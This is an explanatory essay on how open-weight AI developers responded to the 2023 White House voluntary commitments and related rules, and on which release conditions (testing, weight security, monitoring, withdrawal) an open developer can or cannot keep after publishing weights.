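# Open-source AI developers' objections to safety commitments that restrict or condition model release

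## What do release commitments ask of a developer?

A release commitment is a promise that limits when or how a developer may release an AI model, or that sets conditions the developer must meet first. Some are voluntary and others are required by law. Governments began collecting voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023. Most of these are promises to test a model before public release and to protect its files from theft. A few rule out release if the risk is too high.

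All this fits a company that keeps its model on its own computers and sells access to it. Other developers, including companies such as Meta, Mistral and Stability AI and non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, put models online for anyone to download. Open developers have objected that some of the promises are impossible to keep once a model is on other people's machines, that they favour large closed companies, or that they reduce outside scrutiny of AI. The strength of those objections depends first on what companies promised. In the White House commitments of July 2023, the first major set, companies promised less than a quick reading suggests.

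### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A modern AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the model can turn a question into a useful answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers send requests through a web page or a software interface (an API) and receive only the answers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download.

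Offering a model for download mainly affects the developer's control over it. Outsiders can then change the model in ways its developer never planned, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. They often do this by fine-tuning, or training the model further on new data, which takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune it until it stops refusing dangerous requests and then share the altered copy.

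The developer also can't take the model back after release. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, can delete a page, but people who have already downloaded the weights can go on sharing them. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also run the model on their own hardware, which lets banks and hospitals keep their data in-house but prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used and watching for abuse.

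None of these differences is absolute. Users also get past closed models' safeguards with prompts, as NTIA acknowledged, and very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request is more likely to work. Removing a model from a hosting site deters many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But a determined person will find a copy, and a developer that discovers a flaw after release cannot make anyone install the fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, is one of the two organisations behind the framework, so critics of open release are not the only ones who hold this view.

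The release decision matters much more for an open model because the developer makes it only once, whereas a company with a closed model can launch it, watch what goes wrong and tighten the filters the following week.

Most downloadable models are not open source under the Open Source Initiative's formal definition, though people often call them that. The definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the AI system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot share may stay private if it is completely described. Meta's Llama models fail on at least two counts, because their licence restricts users and Meta does not publish the training code.

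There are many options between fully open and fully closed release. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API without releasing the weights. BLOOM came with weights, data and code, but with limits on use. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, treat datasets, code and weights as separate components that a developer can each release more or less fully. They also distinguish the model from the system around it. A chatbot company may add a content filter and log what users ask, but a download of the weights includes neither.

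For most release commitments, only the weights matter. A university group that publishes everything can't get the copies back, and neither can a company that publishes only the weights under a restrictive licence, so "open developer" here covers both. They differ only if a commitment obliges the developer to restrict what users may do. Meta could write such a restriction into a licence, but a strictly open-source project could not do so without its model ceasing to be open source.

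### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It put out two documents, which don't match perfectly. One is a press fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The other, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), sets out the commitments in detail. There are eight:

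1. Red-team new models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make them do what they should not.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance with bounties.
5. Give users a way to tell that audio or images came from an AI system.
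6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Only the first, third and sixth commitments have much to do with releasing a model. The red-teaming promise is the most concrete. Companies agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, what a model can do when it controls other tools, whether it can copy itself, and societal harms such as discrimination. The detailed clause ties this testing to "all major public releases" of the models it covers. The preamble and the fact sheet, not this clause, place the testing before release.

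Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The model-specific promises therefore did not cover any model that people could already download in July 2023.

The meaning of "current" after that date is unclear. If the threshold stays at its July 2023 level, many later models exceed it, including open ones. If it moves with the industry, the commitments cover only a model more capable than everything else on the market, and open models have usually trailed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts their lag behind the leading closed models at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. If the threshold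 does move, an open developer could publish strong models for years without having to provide a red-team report.

The White House closed that gap for the next group, intentionally or not. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, noticed that the September version instead covered models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself had produced. This reverses the result for a smaller company. Stability AI could stay far behind the industry leaders indefinitely and still have each new best model in scope.

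The third commitment is headed "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Under it, the companies agree to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights "in an appropriately secure environment to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". In the fact sheet, but not in the detailed document, they also agree that it is vital that weights "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered".

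The commitment can be read as only a duty to protect the weights from theft and leaks until the company decides to publish them. Nearly all of the detailed wording supports this interpretation. "Unreleased" limits the duty to weights that are still private, and an "unsanctioned" release is a leak or theft. Under this reading, Meta could secure a model's weights one day and publish them the next without breaking the commitment.

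The anti-theft reading is the better one, though the fact sheet can also be read as requiring a company to consider the security risks before it publishes a model's weights. An opponent of open release could cite that second reading, but even then the company would only have to consider the risks. The fact sheet doesn't specify how bad they must be before the company has to withhold the weights, who considers them, or whether anyone outside sees the result. The wording is also weaker than in the surrounding sentences, where the companies "commit" to things, because here they only "agree" that something is vital. Wang and colleagues evidently adopted the anti-theft reading when they scored the signatories, since they looked for cybersecurity practices, an insider-threat programme and limits on staff access, and had no item on how a company decides to publish.

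Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI that gives their own views. They counted open-sourcing and the principles behind release decisions among the announcement's notable omissions. They found that it used the phrase "only when intended" without explaining how a company should decide whether to release a model. This didn't surprise them, since the seven companies disagreed. Meta had chosen to publish some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant and some had warned of misuse.

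Ee and O'Brien found another gap that affects closed models just as much. The companies promised to red-team their models but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release them. The commitments did not require senior managers to see the findings before approving a release, or outside experts to test the final version instead of an earlier one that may change in further training. The sixth commitment in the detailed document comes closest, since it has companies publish the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", but it does not give a standard for judging fitness.

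### Four things a condition can demand

The White House text is one example of conditions on model release. Such conditions can commit a developer to testing the model first, guarding its weights, reporting to a government, or withholding the model above some level of risk. These commitments place very different burdens on an open developer, though all can be grouped under "safety".

The White House red-teaming clause requires developers to test a model before releasing it. An open developer can run the same tests as any other, but its testers also have to consider how other people may alter the model later. The clause doesn't prevent release, even if the results are alarming.

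Whether a commitment to guard model weights allows open release depends on when the commitment ends. The third White House commitment, which includes an insider-threat programme, stops applying to a model's weights once the company publishes them. A rule that required a developer to keep the weights secure for as long as the model exists would in effect ban open-weight release, even if it never mentioned open models.

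The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers of very large models to report to the government. Basdevant and colleagues give its threshold as a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the most advanced models at 10²⁵. Compute thresholds apply whether or not the weights are open, and a developer could file its report and publish the model in the same week. Under the second White House commitment, which is much looser, companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with governments. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that only two of the sixteen signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had done so beyond ordinary disclosure.

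Of the four demands, only withholding above a threshold is designed so that a developer may end up keeping a finished model to itself. The framework by Tse and colleagues adopts "red lines", which are outcomes that nobody should accept in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stricter measures. Such thresholds determine decisions about release. The framework sets earlier warning triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones because an open developer cannot ban accounts or apply server-side filters after publication. A threshold is useless without a test to show whether a model has crossed it, but a company can promise to test without setting a threshold. Seven companies did so in the White House commitments of July 2023, which contain no similar demand to withhold models.

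### Pledges, company policies and laws

The same demand, worded identically, means something different in a pledge to a government, in a company's own policy and in a law.

The commitments are voluntary, so breaking them carries no penalty, and the White House created no means of monitoring them. Wang and colleagues tried to monitor them by scoring all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024, and the average score was 53%. The average was lowest for protecting model weights. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, apparently because its text includes Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while its table gives Palantir full marks. Both figures are low, but the scores measure disclosure, and companies have decent reasons not to describe their security in public. Wang and colleagues also criticize the White House for asking much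 the same of every signatory, including companies that largely don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

A broken pledge can still have legal consequences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that a signatory that breaks its commitments could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and has acted against broken public promises before. Otherwise, the consequences are mostly reputational. People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) that Anthropic deleted the 2023 commitments from its site in March 2025, while its co-founder Jack Clark maintained that the company still intended to honour them.

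A company's own policy is even weaker in one respect, because the company can rewrite it without a government's consent. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, later reported that the company had dropped its commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, though this is a critic's paraphrase of the change. However, an internal policy can be far more specific than anything seven rival companies would sign together.

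A law binds developers whether or not they agree to it. Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI did not sign the White House commitments and have no obligations under them, but a statute with the same wording could cover all three. Legal requirements can still be repealed. The executive order of October 2023 imposed mandatory requirements, and the government later rescinded it, while the voluntary commitments remain in place, at least on paper.

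One form of commitment can lead to another, as the White House intended. It described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. Nick Clegg of Meta, the signatory best known for publishing its weights, welcomed the prospect and predicted that the commitments would give other governments an example to follow, in a statement in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Company policies also contribute to this process. When Anthropic (2025) explained how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, it started with its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

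Of the clauses that concern open developers, the one on securing model weights has spread most widely. Wang and colleagues also find weight security in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and a 2025 US executive order on AI infrastructure. The July 2023 commitment covered only "unreleased" weights, so an open developer could accept it. Whether it can accept a later version depends on whether that version keeps the word "unreleased".

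## How did open-source developers respond to the commitments of 2023?

Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download, on 18 July 2023 and signed the White House commitments three days later. Of all the signatories, Meta had the most to lose from limits on open release, but it showed no sign of seeing the commitments as a threat.

Open-source developers raised many objections in 2023, but most were not about the commitments. They and their allies wrote against a proposed licence for building advanced AI, the EU's draft AI Act and, by November, parts of a US executive order. The harshest critics of the commitments wanted them to be stricter.

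### Meta signs in July

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the release of Llama 2 by writing that "it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open". Meta also argued that the release would improve safety, because thousands of outside developers would stress-test the model, find its problems and help to fix them, and Meta's own staff would learn from watching (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, Fortune). The company said outside testers had already red-teamed Llama 2, and it published a use policy that prohibited using the model for crime or warfare.

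By its own account, Meta had done most of what the red-teaming commitment requires before it signed, even though the model it tested was too weak for the commitment to cover, so signing required little extra work.

OpenAI signed the same text as Meta. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had said in March that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". The two companies could agree only because the White House let each company decide whether to publish its weights. Ee and O'Brien recorded an early split. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to identify good safety practice, without Meta as a founder. The second White House commitment has companies set up or join a forum to develop shared standards, so four companies with closed flagship models began work on those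 standards without the main open developer.

Meta relied heavily on outside developers to keep Llama 2 safe after release, and it gave them a Responsible Use Guide. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), which reviewed the guide that November, was sympathetic to open models but found that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in the people who built on Llama 2 and that its advice to them was frustratingly vague. For instance, the guide told developers to examine each layer of their product for risks but did not work through examples of how to do so. None of this broke a White House commitment, since the July text doesn't cover what a developer owes to people who modify its model.

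### Howard's case against licensing

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is one of the fullest arguments against restricting release, but it came out eleven days before the White House announcement, so it can't be a reply to the pledges. Jeremy Howard is a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches and researches machine learning. He argued mainly against "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, with a regulator or a licensing system to enforce them. Many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI and Google. Howard also argued against the European Parliament's version of the AI Act.

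Howard compares general-purpose models to computers and pens. Nobody can build a computer that is useful for everything except writing blackmail threats, and likewise nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee therefore has to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

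The staff of the company that trained the model still have full access to it. They can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build the next one, while customers can only type questions. Howard concedes that this unequal access does limited damage if AI turns out to be merely useful, but in that case the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might benefit a few big firms. The white paper, however, is concerned with AI that becomes extraordinarily powerful. In that case, he argues, everyone who wants power will want the full model. A large corporation or a government can train one, for perhaps $100 million at the time. Others can get a copy through bribery, blackmail or hacking, because the model is only a file. The rules would then mainly keep the model from law-abiding people who aren't rich.

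Howard also doubts that governments could enforce such rules without intolerable surveillance. Gaming graphics cards can train AI models, and volunteers could pool their machines over the internet, so a serious ban would require monitoring how people use their home computers. He would rather regulate risky uses, make people liable for the harm they do with AI, and require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. He liked the parts of the AI Act that took this approach.

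Howard points out that the developer of an open model could never give the same assurances as the developer of an approved closed one, even if both models had exactly the same training, because anyone could retrain the open model. Supporters of licensing could accept this point entirely and conclude that nobody should publish such a model. They disagree with Howard about whether misuse by the public is a greater danger than a few organisations having the technology to themselves.

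The White House commitments didn't require a guarantee, so Howard's argument applies to them only if they were a step towards the licences he feared.

He also argued for patience on the grounds that "we have time," citing two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Readers who think that number is far too low can still accept his worry about concentrated power, but they have much less reason to wait.

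### Open developers and the EU's AI Act

On 26 July, five days after the White House announcement, six organisations published a joint paper about the EU's AI Act rather than the White House commitments. The signatories were Hugging Face, GitHub (where programmers share code), EleutherAI, LAION (a non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models), and Creative Commons and Open Future, which both campaign for open access to knowledge. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that the paper was a response to the rules for foundation models that the European Parliament had added to its version of the Act.

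The coalition feared that the EU's AI Act might regulate "upstream" projects, which share components for other people to build on, as if they were commercial products or deployed systems, as GitHub explained in *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. A student who uploads a model to a public page may have no customers or legal department, and may not know who is using it.

The full paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, does not ask the EU to leave AI alone. Its authors say outright that openness is not enough to ensure good outcomes and that AI needs regulation. They made five requests:

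1. Define the components of an AI system clearly.
2. State that working together on open components and posting them in public repositories does not bring a developer under the Act.
3. Have the EU's planned AI Office work with the open-source community.
4. Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions under the exemption for research.
5. Set duties for foundation models in proportion, with separate treatment for different uses and ways of developing them, including open source.

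Some of the paper's figures show why the definitions mattered so much to the coalition. Of the twenty most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, individuals owned nine, universities and startups owned another nine, and large technology companies owned two. Several hundred open models already fitted the draft Act's definition of a foundation model. EleutherAI's Pythia project, which lets researchers study how language models change as they learn, consists of 16 models with 154 saved snapshots of each. The coalition counts each snapshot as a separate model, so a carelessly written rule that required paperwork for every published model could require 2,464 sets of it from this one project.

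The paper also gave an example of how openness helps scrutiny. Lensa, an app that turns selfies into flattering illustrations, was producing sexualised pictures of women. It used Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI had helped to release and that was trained on a dataset published by LAION. A reporter could search the dataset and find pictures that encouraged the behaviour. This is a good example of the value of open data, but a company that publishes only its model's weights, as Meta does with Llama, gives a reporter nothing comparable to search.

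All five requests concern European law, and neither Hugging Face nor EleutherAI signed the White House pledges, so the paper is a poor guide to their views on the pledges. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023) is a better guide for Hugging Face. Delangue, its chief executive, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 22 June, a month before the pledges, and took a fairly moderate position. He said that closed systems shut out auditors and can hide illegal data, that fully open ones can attract malicious users, and that developers of both need to reduce the risks. He described how Hugging Face lets developers control who may download sensitive models. He also wanted thorough documentation for every AI system, open or closed, partly because writing down serious risks might discourage a developer from going further in an unsafe direction.

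He would probably have had little trouble with the White House's requirements to test models and report on their limits, though this is an inference from testimony he gave before the pledges existed.

Delangue also told Congress that open developers were doing well by the EU's standards. A Stanford study had scored companies and research groups against the draft AI Act, and BigScience, the Hugging Face-supported project behind the BLOOM model, was the only one to score above 75%. Several companies, including Anthropic, scored under 25%. An open project could score well and still face the "impractical barriers" that the coalition said a month later the Act would create, because a group that publishes all its work will do well on disclosure but may be unable to afford a compliance department. This suggests that the coalition objected to certain duties in the Act, but not to transparency.

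### The complaint that the pledges were too weak

Meanwhile, researchers and policy analysts criticised the pledges for not going far enough. On 24 July, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023).

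The next day Tech Brew (2023) published an interview with the linguist Emily Bender and Brandie Nonnecke, who directs a technology policy lab at Berkeley. Both expected little from the pledges and had more faith in the Federal Trade Commission, which had just opened an investigation of OpenAI. Bender thought the pledges were too influenced by hype about machines becoming sentient. She guessed that Nvidia and IBM, which signed seven weeks later, might be missing from the list because they didn't engage in such hype.

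By the end of the month, Nonnecke (2023) was more generous, defending the commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* while acknowledging that it was easy to call them too weak, too vague and too late.

The most detailed complaint came on 26 July 2023 in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, by David Morar and Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America. They gave the companies some credit for making reasonably detailed statements, but objected that the companies had set no deadlines and so could put off a public report whenever a product launch was more urgent. They also objected that nobody outside the companies would audit them, and that campaigners and academics would have a say only when a company chose to consult them. Morar and Trivedi wanted interim reports, independent audits and agreed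 consequences for companies that broke their commitments. Without these, they warned, the pledges might amount to "little more than a self-governance thought experiment".

Three months later, Morar signed Mozilla's statement in defence of open AI. He evidently saw no conflict between tougher commitments and open models, and the July text doesn't create one. Every change he and Trivedi asked for would bind both Meta and OpenAI, and a company could comply with all of them and still publish its weights.

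### Why did Stability AI sign?

On 12 September the White House announced eight more signatories. For the question of open release, Stability AI is the interesting name in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It was a small company by comparison with Google or Microsoft, and publishing models was what it was known for. (Its licence for Stable Diffusion forbids unlawful and misleading uses, so the model isn't open source in the strict sense.)

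Stability AI never gave much of a reason for signing the pledges. In its *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, the company said that it was committed to developing AI safely and had signed them "to that end". When it later joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, it listed the pledges among its efforts to "advance open, safe and responsible AI", alongside its membership of the AI Alliance, an industry and university group that promotes open development. Companies naturally sound willing when they describe themselves to senators or a government institute, but Stability AI put "open" and "safe" side by side and apparently didn't think the pledges set openness against safety.

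Stability AI's earlier actions in 2023 help explain its response to the commitments. In March, Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the company agreed to let members of the public test its models at an event that the White House supported. That same month, it wrote to Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who were holding hearings on AI, to make the case for open models, and included a paper on how the government should oversee AI (Stability AI, 2023).

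In that paper the company warned that "overbroad rules" could eliminate open innovation. It asked lawmakers to take account of the many parties that contribute to an AI system, from the firm that rents out the computers to the one that builds the app. It also asked them to judge a model's risk by factors such as its size, its training data and whether it can act on other systems, since a model that can move money is more worrying than one running alone on a laptop. Finally, it wanted them to consider industry standards and best practice before regulation.

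The pledges gave Stability AI much of what its paper sought. They were voluntary, and the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), acknowledges that different parties have different responsibilities and that companies should set priorities according to what each system can do. Those lines closely resemble Stability AI's paper, though there is no evidence that the company negotiated them.

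The September text also left Stability AI's business intact. The duty to guard weights covers "unreleased" ones, as it did in July. The company would have to red-team each new best model and publish a report on it, which takes work but doesn't prevent release. The clause on marking AI-generated pictures and sound probably meant the most to Stability AI because it specialised in images, and it had told the senators in May that it was already adopting standards for identifying such content. In its statements about signing, the company didn't address whether a mark survives once users can alter the software that adds it.

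Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, testified to a House of Lords inquiry in London on the afternoon of the announcement, according to the transcript of the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). At another session, with witnesses from Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, the committee's chair said she hoped to understand what worried supporters of open source about moves on safety and testing. By then, British politicians, at least, were treating this worry as a known position.

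### The executive order and the letters of the autumn

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, required any company training a model above a compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations for most models, to tell the government about the training, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. The order deferred the question of open release and told the Commerce Department to gather views on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights.

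A few days later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, organised a letter to Biden objecting to how the order defined the models it covered. The signatories argued that the definition was broad enough to include small companies and open-source projects, and would impose reporting duties on them that only the largest firms could manage.

They had a point about the wording. The order's general definition of a "dual-use foundation model" takes in models with as few as tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), which is the size of the largest Llama 2. The Commerce Department could also change the compute threshold later. But the threshold that applied in the meantime was far away. New America gives Llama 2's largest version as 70 billion parameters and its training data as two trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is six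 operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

Under the order as it stood in November 2023, Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, would have had to report to the government only for a training run about 120 times bigger than Llama 2's. A volunteer collective therefore had nothing to fear from the order, though it had some reason to fear a lower threshold.

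Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, brought together a much wider group for its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which New America dates to the day after the order. The signatories grant that people can abuse open models but say the same is true of closed ones. They call the idea that tight private control is the only way to protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". In their view, openness helps independent researchers find risks, helps regulators monitor large systems and makes it easier for newcomers to compete.

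The signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta. Government ministers from France and Taiwan also signed, as did a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tight regulation of the technology industry. The list eventually grew to 1,821 names.

The statement had to be general for such a broad group to sign it. The signatories warn against rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" without saying which kind that is, and they admit that they disagree about how developers should release open models. The statement does not mention the executive order, the White House pledges, the AI Act or licences. It is good evidence that a broad group wanted policymakers to value openness. Mozilla made clear a week later that it liked much of the executive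 order, so the statement's date doesn't show that it was a protest against the order.

Mozilla's follow-up, *A Third Way on AI* (2023), came out on 7 November. Mozilla praised the US executive order on AI for addressing present harms as well as speculative ones, for asking the Federal Trade Commission to promote competition, and for having the Commerce Department study open models before anyone made rules for them. Andreessen Horowitz, which also supports open-source AI, had a quite different opinion of the order.

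Mozilla was less favorable toward the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Before the summit, the government had asked leading AI companies to publish their policies on testing models, securing the weights and monitoring for misuse. It also asked about "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what level of danger would make a company add protections or stop. This went well beyond the July pledges, which contain no such threshold, but the government was only requesting policies, and each company wrote its own.

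Mozilla objected to the summit's focus on self-regulation by AI companies, which it said "isn't really governance at all". Some people there had also spoken favourably of licensing large language models, but Mozilla thought this would concentrate the industry further. It wanted binding rules that left room for open developers.

Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation and one of the best-known defenders of open source, told the US Senate that he opposed a restrictive licensing system because it would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI (Surman, 2023, *AI Insight Forum*). But he also said that small firms and open-source developers should not escape oversight or binding rules. He was willing to make release conditional on every project, open or not, meeting "minimum criteria of responsible release". He didn't say what the criteria should be, so it is hard to tell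 how much he was conceding.

Surman also disagreed with Howard, who wanted governments to regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone, on the grounds that a model does nothing until someone uses it. Surman told senators to be sceptical of that approach. He argued that some faults, such as bias or a tendency to make things up, are in the model from the start, and that the original developer is usually better placed to fix them than a small company that builds a chatbot on top. He gave the example of a mental health service that adapts a model from a big AI lab and whose chatbot then starts to give harmful advice. He proposed sharing liability along the supply chain, with lighter treatment for open projects, particularly small non-profits. He said, without naming Meta, that a large company that releases open models as part of its business strategy was in a different position.

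### What the objections were aimed at

Sorted by target, the record of 2023 is lopsided.

| Target | Who objected, and why | Support from open developers and allies |
|---|---|---|
| White House pledges | Morar and Trivedi: no deadlines, audits or consequences | Meta and Stability AI signed |
| Proposed licences | Howard, Mozilla and Surman: a few companies would control AI | Surman accepted minimum criteria for release, without a restrictive licence |
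| US executive order | The Andreessen Horowitz letter: definition too broad, reporting too burdensome | Mozilla welcomed much of it |
| EU AI Act | EleutherAI and its co-signatories: duties unsuited to shared components; Howard: rules on models instead of uses | The coalition accepted proportionate rules; Howard backed those on high-risk uses |

None of these open developers or allies objected that a particular White House commitment was impossible for them to keep or unfair to them. Howard, Delangue and Stability AI, in its May letter, were all writing before the commitments were announced. Those who wrote later were concerned with the EU, the executive order, the Bletchley summit or licensing, or named no rule at all. Other developers may well have objected to the commitments in less prominent places, but the famous documents of 2023 are not evidence of a revolt against them.

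Worrying about what would come next was still reasonable, since the September text describes the pledges as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". An open developer could sign the pledges and still oppose a stricter law. Stability AI came close to doing both when it warned senators about overbroad rules in May and signed the pledges in September.

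## Which commitments can a developer not keep after publishing the weights?

In the winter of 2023–24, researchers sympathetic to open models argued that open developers might be unable to meet duties that governments seemed likely to impose. The Stanford policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor, et al., 2023) warned that rules about what people do with a model after release would burden open developers much more than closed ones, even if the rules treated both alike on paper. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, et al., 2024) called such duties "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet. Its 25 authors, who did not write on behalf of their employers, included people from EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta. In the best-known documents of 2023, open developers did not claim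 that the White House pledges were impossible to keep.

Publishing the weights makes some commitments impossible to keep, but not others. Suppose a non-profit with twelve employees trains a language model of 30 billion parameters and puts the weights on Hugging Face. A company trains an identical model, keeps the weights and sells access through an API. Both promise to test the model before release, guard its weights, take reports of flaws, monitor how people use it, label its output, correct its faults and withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

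The White House commitments of July 2023 cover testing models, protecting weights, accepting reports of problems, and labeling images and audio. They do not expressly require developers to monitor users, correct faults or withdraw a model. Those duties cause the non-profit the most trouble, and their absence may be why Meta and Stability AI could sign so easily.

### Testing, guarding the weights and taking reports

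Before release, the non-profit can run every test that the company can. Because anyone can fine-tune a published model, the non-profit should also run a test that the company may be able to skip, in which testers fine-tune the model to behave as badly as possible and see what it does. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) describes this kind of test. The paper came out of a workshop held by GitHub and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaign groups. After publication, the non-profit developer can keep testing and publish what it finds, but it can't test every version that other people make.

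Any outside tester with a copy of the weights might leak them. The company can avoid this risk by giving testers an account on its API. The non-profit could do the same by renting servers for a few weeks. It could even offer the model to the public that way for a while and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. Srikumar and colleagues discuss this sort of staged release and warn that the weights may still leak during the restricted stage. Giving the weights only to approved people is riskier still. Meta tried to limit who could use its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

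The non-profit no longer has to guard its weights once it publishes them, but the company has to pay for security for as long as it keeps the model.

Taking reports of problems is the easiest promise for an open developer to keep. The non-profit can set up an email address and offer a modest bounty before or after release. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that open developers generally don't get the user feedback and logs that closed developers have, so the non-profit lacks information about how far a problem has spread. If someone reports that the model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the company can search its logs to see how many people received that advice, while the non-profit has to wait for more reports.

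### Monitoring use and labelling output

People run open models on their own machines, on general cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, or through specialist hosts such as Together AI, according to Kapoor and colleagues. The developer does not see the prompts or answers by default in any of these cases.

A 30-billion-parameter model doesn't need a data centre. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 60 gigabytes. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, more than thirty laptop models due on sale in autumn 2026 will have a chip with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run models about four times as large.

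The non-profit can promise to read the forums where people discuss its model, follow up reports of abuse and ask specialist hosts what they have noticed, which is roughly what Srikumar and colleagues recommend. It can't promise to notice what someone does with the model on a private laptop. The company can promise to notice what its customers do because the records are on its servers, and it would use those records to catch a customer planning a cyberattack. The same kind of record is a reason a business might prefer to run an open model on its own hardware. The Atlantic Council article illustrates this with a copyright case in which a US judge ordered OpenAI, in January 2026, to hand over twenty million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

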